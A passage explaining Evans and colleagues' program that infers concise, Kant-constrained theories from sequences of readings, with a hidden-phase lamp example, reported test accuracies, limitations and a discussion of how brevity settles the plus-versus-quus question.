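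The theory must also meet four conditions, which are Evans's version of Kant's demand that the mind combine what the senses deliver:

- A chain of relations connects every object to every other.
- Every property belongs to a set of alternatives that exclude one another, such as *on* and *off*.
- The state at each moment obeys the theory's constraints.
- Rules of cause and effect connect each moment to the next.

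The program selects the shortest theory that meets these conditions and reproduces the readings. If the observable properties are not enough, it adds hidden ones. Suppose a lamp's readings are off, on, on, off, on, on. The current reading alone does not determine the next, because "on" is sometimes followed by "on" and sometimes by "off". The program can add three hidden phases that repeat in order, with the lamp off in the first and on in the other two. It then predicts that the lamp will be off next.

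A learner that kept only what the two "on" readings share would have treated them as the same. Progress here came from adding a difference that nobody could observe. Each phase also has a fixed place in a rule, as the members of Cassirer's series do, so the phases are more than arbitrary labels.

Evans and colleagues tested whether the program could predict readings that they had held back.

| kind of task | number of tasks | correct |
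|---|---|---|
| rows of cells that change according to their neighbours | 256 | 97% |
| drum rhythms and nursery tunes | 30 | 73% |
| letter and number sequences like those in intelligence tests | 30 | 77% |
| readings from two kinds of sensor, light and touch | 20 | 85% |
| moving objects that hide one another | 20 | 90% |

The program did much better than the neural networks it was compared with, and about as well as people on the letter and number sequences, although nobody had designed it for intelligence tests. It needed very few readings, and a person can read the theories it produces. But the readings were already divided into discrete symbols, and the search becomes slow as theories get longer. A later version added a neural network that turned pixels into symbols, and learned the rules of a simple block-pushing game.

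Kant's conditions do not exclude a theory like quus. A theory in which the lamp runs through its three phases twice and then stays on forever could be just as unified. The program rejects this theory because it needs extra hidden phases to count the cycles, which makes it longer. The program therefore selects plus over quus for brevity, and how brief a theory is depends on the terms used to write it.
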